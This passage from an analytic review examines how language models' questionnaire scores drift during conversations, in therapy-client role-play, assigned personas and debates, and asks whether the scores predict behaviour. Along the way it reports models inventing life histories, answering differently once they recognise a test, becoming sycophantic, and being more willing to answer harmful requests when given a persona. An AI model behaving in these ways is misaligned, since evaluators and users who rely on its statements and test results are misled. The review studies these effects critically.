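| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 2 | 23 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 7 | 27 | 21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 1 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 11 | 6 | 20 | 15 |
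| Qwen2 72B | 11 | 11 | 16 | 16 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more, and they attribute this to the models inventing personal experiences. The small models often replied that, as an AI, they had none. The larger ones described a family holiday at the beach, a doctorate, and an audition for the school play. The researchers argue that these models then treat the invented details as facts about themselves, and their scores change accordingly.

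### Does invention explain the drift?

The size trend holds for the totals in the Llama and Mixtral families but not in Qwen2, whose two sizes have almost the same strict total. On the personality subscales alone, Qwen2 reverses the trend, with six subscales unchanged in the small model and eleven in the large one. The researchers' "large" group contains only one model, Llama 3.1 405B, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models.

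The questions were written to produce some of the drift. A person who has swapped life stories and embarrassing memories with a stranger should rate that stranger differently as a friend, and Llama 3.1 70B's friendship ratings changed far more than its Big Five scores. Llama 3.1 8B's friendship ratings changed little, perhaps because it kept answering as a program. Its stability in the table may therefore mean only that it never took part in the conversation.

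The changes in the Big Five were small even where they were significant. For each subscale, the paper reports a value labeled Q, the statistic of the Friedman test, which compares repeated measurements by rank. These values cannot be Q, because with three measurements Q has to exceed 5.99 to be significant, and the paper marks values as low as 0.012 as clearly significant. They fit Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no consistent change) to 1 (the three measurements fall in the same order every time). The two statistics are related by Q = W × N × (k − 1), where k is the number of measurements and N the number of sets of scores.

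If N is 400 (20 conversations × 2 copies × 10 runs of the questionnaire), W is significant once it reaches 5.99 / 800 ≈ 0.0075. The asterisks in the paper change at the values this formula predicts for all three significance levels, so the tests seem to have counted ten runs on the same transcript as ten independent observations. If those runs were nearly identical, the effective N was closer to 40, and W would have to reach about 0.075. Only three of the 45 Big Five results in the main experiment reach that threshold, all from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

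A non-significant result is also weak evidence of stability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For example, a model may score as more extraverted after describing itself as a karaoke singer in one conversation, and less extraverted after describing itself as a solitary reader in another. If such inventions do cause drift, the spread of scores between conversations would show it better than the average.

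The missing baseline is the most serious problem. Before the first measurement, the models had already answered twelve questions, including one that asked for their life story. In the simulated conversations that Xing and colleagues ran, most of the change came within the first few exchanges. If the same happened here, Choi and colleagues began measuring after most of the change had occurred. Their results can show how scores drifted during the conversation, but not how far they moved from the scores the models would have given with no prior conversation.

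They put the transcript into the system prompt, told the model that its name was "assistant", and asked it to answer considering the conversation between user and assistant. The model was therefore reading about a character with its own name, and, as in PTCBENCH, some of the change may come from following the prompt's instructions.

Invented details remain a plausible cause of the changes in scores, but the researchers did not check whether conversations with more of them had larger changes. A direct test would replace the sentence about karaoke in a finished transcript with one about a quiet evening at home, keep everything else the same, and ask the extraversion items again. A lower score would show that the karaoke detail had raised the original one.

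Choi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B personas, some emotionally sensitive and others outgoing and goal-oriented, to see whether a fixed identity would prevent drift. For GPT-4o, the number of unchanged subscales rose from five to six with the sensitive personas and fell to two with the outgoing ones. For Llama, it rose from seven to ten with the sensitive personas and to sixteen with the outgoing ones. The researchers conclude that a persona doesn't guarantee consistency, which is fair for GPT-4o. Llama's improvement may partly come from the smaller sample, because they ran only ten conversations for each kind of persona and a change had to be about twice as large to be significant.

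### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) told chatbots that they were psychotherapy clients and the researcher was their therapist. The researchers took their questions from a published list for human clients, covering early experiences, relationships, failure and the future. The therapist reassured the model that it would be "safe, supported and heard" and followed up on whatever it mentioned. The researchers never suggested in their prompts that training had been painful.

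Gemini described pretraining as waking in a room with a billion televisions on, called the people who trained it strict parents, and said that attempts to trick it in safety tests had taught it to distrust warmth. Grok spoke of "invisible walls". ChatGPT was more guarded, but described the strain of refusing the people it is meant to help. Claude declined to play the client, said that it had no feelings or inner experience, and turned the conversation back to the user.

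The researchers then gave the other three chatbots, in the same role, about twenty clinical and personality questionnaires. They presented each questionnaire one item per message and also as a whole in a single message. The table shows three of the questionnaires. The GAD-7 measures anxiety from 0 to 21. In people, scores from 10 count as moderate and scores from 15 as severe. The Penn State Worry Questionnaire runs from 16 to 80, and the Trauma Related Shame Inventory from 0 to 72.

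| Product mode | Anxiety, by item | Anxiety, whole | Worry, by item | Worry, whole | Shame, by item | Shame, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 | 80 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 | 47 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 27 | 16 | 47 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 | 51 | 46 | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 49 | 76 | 1 | 49 |

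ChatGPT with Extended Thinking went from the highest possible worry score to the lowest when it received all the items at once. Khadangi and colleagues link such drops to test recognition, since ChatGPT and Grok often identified the complete questionnaires. This is consistent with Salecha and colleagues' results from showing GPT-4 more items at a time. But Gemini 3.0 Fast's shame score rose from 1 to 49, so recognizing a questionnaire doesn't always push a model towards healthy answers. Khadangi and colleagues give one score per condition and don't report the spread between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be random variation.

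On the Big Five, all three families had comparatively low neuroticism, even though several had high anxiety scores on the clinical scales. The clinical scores are more likely to reflect the items' similarity to what the models had just said about themselves than a change in general disposition, which should have raised neuroticism too. The researchers never gave the questionnaires without the therapy conversation first, however, so the size of any shift is unknown for both kinds of scale.

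### The effect of the interviewer's manner

The current version of the paper adds four controlled experiments, with 525 sessions on five product variants. The experiment most relevant to questionnaire answers kept the same thirteen open questions and varied the interviewer's manner across four conditions, with 25 sessions in each. Every session ended with the GAD-7, given one item at a time.

| Condition | What the model was told | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
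|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapy | It is the client, and can fully trust the therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | It is the client, and must restate each answer in a more balanced way | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | It is the respondent in a structured interview | 0.04 | 0% |
| Boundary | It should say so if describing feelings would be misleading | 0.00 | 0% |

In the boundary condition, one model refused all seven items, so the average for that condition comes from 24 sessions. When asked afterwards, the models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, including those where they had reported severe anxiety. Recognizing the test therefore can't explain the low scores in the other two conditions.

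The models talked about themselves in every condition, and they described their training and limits about as often in the neutral interview as in the warm one. But they used more emotional language in the warm interview. The researchers counted themes such as shame, replacement and pressure from being evaluated, and found an average of 1.78 per answer in the warm condition and 0.40 in the neutral one. Unlike a description of its rules as constraints, a model's description of the same rules as a source of shame is relevant to the questionnaire item "Feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge".

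This supports the idea that models answer items consistently with what they have said about themselves, but doesn't prove it, because the instruction stayed in the input along with the conversation. A model told to be a therapy client might report anxiety even before it said anything about itself. The neutral interview also differed in several other ways, including the role, the warmth and the requested length of the answers.

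The cognitive therapy result is consistent with the warm one. After each answer, the model had to find a global negative belief in that answer, offer a more balanced version and restate the answer. The restated answers contained fewer of the themes (28% fewer according to one passage of the paper, 37% according to another), yet this condition had the highest anxiety scores. The exercise may have raised the scores by making the model state thirteen negative beliefs that it might not otherwise have mentioned. Ben-Zion's relaxation texts, which lowered GPT-4's anxiety scores, did not require the model to state negative beliefs.

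### A conflict narrative, or an invited story

Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a tendency to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation, constraint and a worth that depends on being useful. In their view, the conversation only determines whether the models express this schema in emotional or technical language. They do not claim that the models suffer or are conscious.

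The researchers' main evidence comes from comparing 100 sessions in which the model kept the whole conversation with 100 in which each question went into a new chat. They coded every answer for eleven themes, and the totals differed by only 0.13 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.41). However, the number of themes rose over successive questions when the model kept the history and fell slightly when it did not, so earlier self-description did have some effect.

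But each new chat still opened with the same setup, which in half the sessions made the model a therapy client, so removing the history removed the model's earlier statements about itself but not the invitation to make them. The researchers also stress that the first answers had the same number of themes in both conditions (2.33 on average). These should match whatever the cause, because no earlier answers come before the first question in either condition.

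One question in this experiment asked the model to name the recurring themes of "the earlier conversation". Answers from new chats, which had no earlier conversation, still contained 75% as many of the coded themes as answers from models that had had one. Some models seem to have supplied themes to fit the question.

The questions themselves prompt the story that the researchers found. They ask about the model's earliest days, a recurring fear, a time it failed, its "inner critic", and what healing would look like. A model that accepts the client's role has to answer, and the facts it can draw on about itself are that companies trained it, test it, restrict it and replace it. Therapy writing and memoirs in its training data show how a client might talk about such events. Different models would then tell similar stories without any stable schema behind them.

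The coding may overstate how persistent the schema is. Five of the eleven themes are largely descriptive, such as references to training or to limits. The question that produced the most themes, about 4.5 per answer, was "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?" Any accurate reply mentions evaluation, and a thorough one also mentions training and limits. The themes therefore persisted under an instruction to use unemotional, third-person language partly because the models could still describe themselves correctly. Shame disappeared from all 175 answers given under that instruction.

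Two other results are harder to explain by the role alone. When the researchers replaced therapy with a workplace-style performance review, Grok produced more of the themes, although the prompt asked which failures it worried about. When they interrupted a therapy session to say that the client felt no shame and did not regard evaluation as punishment, the themes did not detectably decrease. This correction used several of the words it was meant to dismiss, which may have led the models to keep using them. An instruction not to treat earlier self-descriptions as memories reduced the themes by 0.67 per answer, mostly in Gemini.

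The researchers compare their explanation with two rivals, role-play and the build-up of conversation, across ten tests. They find their own consistent with nine. In their summary, role-play fits three tests, the other seven are inconclusive about it, and none rules it out. The results are compatible with a schema but don't strongly favour it over a well-known script.

When the study first appeared, Nature's *Chatbots in therapy* reported both the claim that the models were doing more than playing a role and the scepticism of outside scientists. According to HMP Global, a medical education company, many researchers cautioned that the answers might reflect patterns in training data full of writing about trauma and mental health. The controlled experiments address part of this objection by showing that the themes do not depend on a long conversation. They can't rule out the influence of training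 data, because every model tested had learned from such text.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) examines a related proposal by Wekenborg and colleagues, who used written scenarios to induce states such as sadness in models and suggested testing psychological treatments on those models. Such tests are useful only if the state in the model corresponds to a process in people. Interpreting a model's GAD-7 score of 14 as moderate anxiety requires the same correspondence. Khadangi and colleagues avoid this interpretation by using the human score ranges only as reference points.

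An experiment could test the effects of the client role and the self-description separately. Researchers would give the GAD-7 immediately after the client instruction, before any open questions, and again after a warm therapy transcript with that instruction removed. If the first score were already near 13, the models would be answering as a typical therapy client, and their stories about training would have little effect on the score. If the instruction alone produced scores near zero and the transcript alone produced higher ones, the model's own account of itself would be the cause.

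## Long conversations and characters the model was told to play

Most of the conversations described so far contained something that could change a score by itself, such as a car crash, a cynical customer or a therapist's question about childhood. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers need a bland conversation and a score they can predict. They can predict a score if they assign the model a persona, which the chatbot in Xing and colleagues' 60-message conversations did not have. For example, a model told to play an adult who is constantly distracted should start with a high distractibility score, and any later fall shows how much of the character the model has lost.

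### Eighteen turns with a neutral listener

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models play adults with strong, moderate or very few symptoms of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Four models were closed (GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1) and three had public weights (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.2). The researchers wrote each persona in three formats. The first described the symptoms in sentences, using words such as "frequently" or "sometimes" to set their strength. The second rated inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity out of 7, and the third reworded and reordered the sentences from the first. In other conversations, the models had no persona.

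The model first described a typical workday, and a second model kept the conversation going by asking simple questions without giving opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the first model filled in a 12-item index, scored from 0 to 36, from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales. Three raters (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) read the conversation so far, but not the persona description, and filled in the observer version. The table gives averages over 1,370 conversations.

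| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 12 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer, turn 6 | Observer, turn 12 | Observer, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Few symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

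For personas with strong symptoms, self-report rose by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18, while the observer rating fell by 3.5. The observer rating fell in all three formats, by 4.0 points with the sentences, 3.7 with the reworded version and 2.7 with the numbers. It also fell in all seven models, by 1.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 5.5 points (GPT 5.1).

Between turns 6 and 18, the strong and moderate personas both lost about 24% of their distance from a model with no persona. Observers rated the strong persona 16.1 points above that model at turn 6 and 12.2 points above it at turn 18. For the moderate persona, the gap shrank from 11.8 to 9.0 points.

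The steady self-report is limited evidence that the model kept the persona, because the persona description stays in the input throughout. If the description includes "You are easily distracted by external stimuli", the model can answer a question about distraction almost directly from it, whatever the model has written since. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the model could see the description when it rated itself and the observers could not. For the moderate persona, self-report could hardly have revealed a loss anyway, because a model that had dropped the persona entirely would have scored about 15, less than two points lower.

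Without a persona, the models' average self-report rose by only 0.4 points after a neutral conversation, but individual models moved in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 12.4 to 15.6, while Llama's fell from 16.3 to 13.8. Each figure comes from about 20 conversations. Llama's fall is roughly three times its standard error, so it is probably not chance, although Llama had also spent those conversations describing a workday it never had.

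The observer ratings have problems too. The researchers point out that the subject may have moved away from anything that reveals symptoms, that the listener gave the model little reason to show them, and that raters may judge a long text differently from a short one. At each checkpoint the raters read the whole conversation so far, so the early turns also counted in the later ratings. If the raters averaged what they read, the ratings of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 would correspond to 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4 for the three separate segments, a fall of 6.1 points instead of 3.5. Agreement between the raters also dropped, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five psychologists had found the raters' scores sensible, but they read 20 single narratives, not long conversations.

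The same group corrected part of this in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), with 3,952 conversations of nine turns. Raters saw only the latest three turns. The model answered the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answers did not stay in the main conversation for it to repeat later. In some conversations, the partner sent the same nine messages to every model, regardless of the replies.

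### Nine exchanges with simulated patients

The researchers in the ADHD experiments invented the personas, so there was no correct score to compare the models' answers with. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, used five published case descriptions of patients whose scores on the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire were known. The global score runs from 0 to 6, and the prompts left out the patients' scores. Five models each played the patients in nine exchanges with a scripted, non-judgemental interviewer, and answered the questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth.

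Self-report scores rose in four of the five models, by between 0.08 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 0.22 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). They fell by 0.09 in the fifth, GPT OSS 120B, which was not a statistically significant change. The four increases were statistically significant but clinically small, since even the largest was less than 4% of the scale.

The models' scores had little room to rise, because the models exaggerated the illness from the start. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, while the six models in a companion experiment gave her scores between 4.08 and 5.37 after writing a single narrative. They rated concern about weight and body shape near the maximum for every patient. Most of the upward drift was in restraint, the subscale on food rules and avoiding food, which rose by 0.21 to 0.74. Longer conversations therefore moved the models' scores further from the real patients' scores.

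The interviewer's manner was neutral, but all the questions concerned eating. Each answer added statements about avoided meals to the transcript, and a model that answers consistently with them will report more restraint. So the drift could come from the model's descriptions of itself, as in the therapy interviews, and not from the length of the conversation.

Changes in observer ratings differed between models. For GPT 5.4, the ratings fell from one block of three exchanges to the next while self-report rose, much as in *Stable Personas*. Both measures rose for Gemini and DeepSeek. Both fell for GPT OSS, with observer ratings falling faster. These differences between models are uncertain because agreement between the three raters was also poor to moderate in the companion experiment (0.14 to 0.43). Experiments with ADHD personas have repeatedly found that self-report stays stable while behaviour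 fades, but this does not hold for every character.

### What reminders restore

If a character fades, reminding the model of it should bring some of it back. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* by having GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play students with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms who were telling a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every fourth message, four judge models rated only the latest four messages on an 18-item ADHD scale, scored from 0 to 54.

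The researchers compared no reminder with three kinds:

- a two-sentence request to remember the persona
- the complete persona description again
- a new instruction of two to four sentences about particular behaviours, written by a separate model

They gave the first two kinds of reminder either on a fixed schedule or when the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its first value, and the behaviour-specific kind only after such a move. Each row of the table covers 200 conversations, and the last column shows how much more slowly the rating fell with reminders than without them.

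| Reminder | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short request | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short request | After a move | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After a move | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific | After a move | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% applies only to the decline after the second rating, because no reminder could take effect earlier. Students without reminders lost about 8 points over the four messages between the first and second ratings, then about 12 over the last five steps, or 2.4 per step. Over the whole conversation, students with behaviour-specific reminders lost 7.7 points, 61% less than the 20 points lost without reminders.

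The behaviour-specific reminder probably worked best because it told the model what to do in its next message. The persona lists about ten symptoms, and a friend's question about group work doesn't indicate which of them fits. For each reminder, the separate model received the persona, the last four messages, and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its first. In an invented example, if restlessness had disappeared from a conversation about homework, the reminder might tell the model to mention getting up from the desk every few minutes. The short request left the model to work out what to do itself, and even the full description did not specify which symptom was missing.

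Leins and colleagues warn that their design can't separate the possible reasons for this success. The behaviour-specific reminder contained more information, came from an additional model and was adapted to the latest messages. Its instructions also used the same 18 items that the judges scored, so the model may have matched the scale's items without portraying the student any better. The target was the first rating rather than the intended persona, so a poor portrayal at the start would have become the standard.

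The reminders had short-lived effects. The researchers inserted each one for a single reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, the rating changed by less than a point across steps with a reminder. It fell by about 5 points across steps without one, but those steps include the steep early decline.

The subject of the conversation may explain part of the 20-point fall in 28 messages, so the fall does not show that the character had almost vanished. A real student might first describe a whole day, with its lost worksheets and interruptions, and then answer questions about one homework task. Two replies about homework give a judge little evidence on 18 symptoms. The researchers had no human conversations to show how far a real student's rating would fall. But behaviour-specific reminders kept the rating at 18.9 with the same kind of partner and subject, so the subject cannot account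 for the whole decline.

### A hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, studied characters in much longer conversations. Seven models (two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash) played eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and Lestat the vampire, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character about its life in half of the dialogues, and in the rest sent ordinary requests from a collection of real conversations, such as planning a trip to Lyon.

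At ten points in each dialogue, the researchers gave the model the conversation so far, followed by a set of test questions. To measure the Big Five, they interviewed the model and had a judge model score its answers, so the results are observer ratings of replies to direct questions. They compared each character's traits with reference values for that character and with the traits of the same model without a persona. As the dialogues grew longer, the traits moved away from the reference values and toward those of the model without a persona, particularly after ordinary requests.

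The change also appeared outside the personality test. Models given a persona were at first more willing to answer harmful requests than models without one, but over the dialogue they refused more of them, as the default assistant did. They also lost some of the persona's style and knowledge and stayed in character less. A character's average traits can therefore change with the length of the conversation. Kovač and colleagues found that the order of characters on a trait can also change with the topic.

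### Why a character fades

One proposed cause is dilution. To produce each word, a model combines information from its whole input, using attention weights that add up to 1. The persona has a fixed length, so its share of the input shrinks as the conversation grows. If the persona description has 130 words and each exchange adds another 130, the description makes up half of the input after one exchange and about 7% after fourteen. Attention doesn't have to be proportional to word count, but it is spread over more and more text. Leins and colleagues point to earlier work that found clear drift within eight rounds and suggested this explanation.

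Dilution alone does not explain why self-report stays steady in the same conversations. A questionnaire item about distraction names the behaviour, so it may act as a behaviour-specific reminder, directing the model's attention to the matching sentence in the persona. A friend's question about the school day gives no such cue. If so, a steady score shows that the model can still find the instruction when prompted, but gives little evidence about whether it uses the instruction without a prompt.

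The model's own recent replies are another possible cause. The CAPE experiment showed that models can continue patterns from their input when answering questionnaires. In a conversation, one calm reply may likewise lead to a calmer one. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines two measures that can detect this. Prompt-to-line consistency compares a reply with the original instructions, and line-to-line consistency compares it with earlier replies. According to Haase and colleagues, the paper found that line-to-line consistency stayed high while agreement with the persona declined. This would happen if each reply were a slightly inaccurate copy of the one before.

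Imitation can also preserve a character. In the dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the interviews filled the transcript with replies in the character's voice, and the character faded less than it did after ordinary requests. A stricter test would keep the user's messages the same and replace the model's later replies with ones strongly in character. If the character returned in the next reply, imitation would be at least part of the cause of the fading.

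The third explanation is that post-training has made the assistant's manner the most likely one, and the model returns to it whenever nothing in the input calls for another. The movement of traits and refusals toward the default in *Persistent Personas?* supports this, as does the equal proportional loss in *Stable Personas*. These mechanisms could also work together, for example if dilution weakens the persona, the default manner replaces it, and imitation then makes the replacement last.

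Having two copies of a model talk to each other shows how its manner develops when no person takes part. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning. By this measure, different models' conversations began close together and then separated, with each model ending in its own region whatever the topic. The separation remained when a neutral instruction to discuss replaced the roles of supporter and opponent.

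When two different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved least, covering 27% of the distance toward its partners' usual end points, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 67%. So the other speaker's manner may strongly influence a model even in a conversation without a persona or an emotional subject. Persona experiments that use a second model as a neutral listener have the same problem.

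These results cover only the wording and style of replies, so they don't show that trait scores would settle in the same way. Ko and Geiping also cite work in which models drifted away from their default assistant character during long conversations with vulnerable users or about the models themselves. Returning to the default may therefore be typical of assigned personas in ordinary conversation, but not of long conversations in general.

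### Opinions after debate and reading

Opinions can change more than any of these persona scores. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions, had them debate or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

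Some answers might have changed simply because the researchers asked twice, but this cannot explain most of the 13.5% for GPT-5. Only 1.7% of its answers changed when it did its own research on political topics.

These percentages show how strongly relevant text can affect a model's answers about its beliefs, but they are a poor estimate of how much neutral text changes a personality score. The text before a question about gun control contained arguments that could reasonably change the answer, and in the debates the partner was also trying to change the model's mind. An item such as "Am the life of the party" asks about the respondent, and a long article about taxation offers no reason to answer it differently.

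The effect of length depended on the task. In one-sided persuasion, models' stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while their choices of action kept changing. Most scores in Xing and colleagues' longer conversations also changed early and then levelled off. With readings of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), conservative texts had more effect the longer they were, while progressive texts mostly had their effect early. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that more capable models often shifted more, and suggests this is because they absorb the accumulated text more deeply.

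### Tens of thousands of tokens

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested assigned characters at this scale. Their longest dialogues had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model. These fitted within each model's input limit, so the models could still read the beginning. The researchers calculate that dialogues of more than 100 rounds are longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was their only closed model, and their largest open model had 49 billion weights. The experiments with newer and larger models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, ended after 28 messages.

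At these lengths, there is much less evidence about the default assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues interviewed each model without a persona, but used the results as a reference for comparing the characters. No experiment described here gave an ordinary assistant a self-report Big Five questionnaire after tens of thousands of tokens of neutral text and compared the change in its answers with retest noise. None compared self-reports with observer ratings of the same conversation at that length either, so the steady self-reports in *Stable Personas* may not last beyond 18 turns.

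Tokens and rounds also increased together in the long dialogues. After 100 requests, a model has read a lot of text and written 100 replies that it can imitate. A single 50,000-token document adds as much text with hardly any replies. Geng and colleagues measured how this kind of reading affects opinions, but its effect on trait scores remains unknown.

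## Whether behaviour changes along with the answers

A shift in questionnaire scores matters more if the model also behaves differently afterwards, for example in how much risk it takes in a game, whether it drops an answer because a user objects, or what it advises someone to do. Most of the experiments described so far recorded only how models rated themselves or how their replies read.

Suppose a model with no prior conversation scores 3.8 on agreeableness and gives in to a user who disagrees in 40% of moral dilemmas. A conversation could change one of these figures without changing the other. The table uses invented numbers to show what a researcher would conclude from the questionnaire alone.

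| What changes | Agreeableness score | Gives way to the user | Conclusion from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and behaviour | 3.8 → 4.3 | 40% → 60% | More agreeable, which is correct |
| Answers only | 3.8 → 4.3 | 40% → 40% | More agreeable, although the model acts as before |
| Behaviour only | 3.8 → 3.8 | 40% → 60% | Stable, although the model gives way more often |

In *Stable Personas*, observer ratings of behaviour fell while self-reports stayed stable. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds and found that both the characters' interview answers and their refusals of harmful requests became more like the default assistant's.

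### Personas that change only the answers

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in twelve models, from a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. In separate sessions, they did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

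- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards cost points, so turning over more cards means taking more risk.
- The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and answers again. Changing its answer counts as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of one's own judgement.
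- The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice, which tests whether its confidence matches its accuracy and stays consistent.
- The model pairs names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", which measures implicit bias.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in that direction.

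The researchers then told the models to be agreeable, using three differently worded prompts, and repeated the questionnaires and the dilemmas. They compared how well each measure predicted whether a model had been given the persona. An agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52 (coefficient 3.95), while a sycophancy score one standard deviation higher multiplied them by only 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67). The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three prompts, so one wording may have changed the behaviour slightly. A persona with strong self-regulation also raised self-regulation scores but did not significantly change how the models played the card game.

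The persona was in the input during both tests, so its absence cannot explain why behaviour stayed steady. The prompts described the persona with trait words that match the questionnaire items. A model could therefore answer the items almost directly from the prompt, as with the ADHD characters, but a moral dilemma contains no such matching words.

### Tasks in the same session and in a fresh one

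Han and colleagues never had a model do a task with its own questionnaire answers in the input. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with eleven models, ran each task with and without those answers. In the same-session condition, the model did the task after the questionnaire in the same conversation and was not told to be consistent. In the separate-session condition, it did the task in a new conversation without its answers.

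The researchers used the Big Five Inventory and a second questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions predict their actions. Its items name the task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". Each task had two versions of this questionnaire, which asked about different policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They ran every version with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, giving about 54 pairs of scores and behaviours for each model and task.

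The table gives average within-model correlations for the second questionnaire. The last column compares a model's behaviour in the two kinds of session under matching settings.

| Task | Score and behaviour, same session | Score and behaviour, separate sessions | Behaviour in one kind of session and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
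| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared when the answers were not in the input. The models' answers were still fairly consistent between sessions (correlation 0.59), so the behaviour had changed. For implicit bias, behaviour was almost the same whether or not the answers were in the input, and the link was negative, so models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. When the researchers pooled all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across separate sessions.

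The same-session correlations partly reflect the wording of the questionnaire. On every task except the card game, each model's results formed two clusters, one for each policy, and score and behaviour had little relationship within a cluster. Asking a model how much it endorses independent judgement can act as a weak instruction to judge independently. Kocielnik and colleagues recognise this effect, noting that models tend to adopt a policy after rating it. The correlation of 0.47 for sycophancy therefore mainly shows that the policy in the questionnaire carried over into the next task.

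### How a questionnaire changes the next task

Behaviour after the Big Five Inventory differed from that in a fresh session on three of the four tasks. The inventory mentions no card game or policy, so it should not act as an instruction for the task.

| Measure | After the Big Five questionnaire | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| Cards turned over, of 32 | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| Share of dilemmas where the model gave way | 0.17 | 0.55 |
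| Change in confidence on review (rescaled) | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Implicit bias | 0.86 | 0.91 |

After answering the questionnaire, the models turned over about 50% more cards and gave way less than a third as often. The earlier experiments used the questionnaire to measure the effect of a prior conversation, but here the questionnaire is the prior context, and it affects the behaviour that researchers want to predict.

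Most users never give a chatbot a personality test, so a fresh session is closer to what they experience. A safety test that put the questionnaire and the dilemmas in one conversation would record a sycophancy rate of 17% for models whose rate was 55% without the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues warn about this and recommend separate sessions for tests meant to predict behaviour in use.

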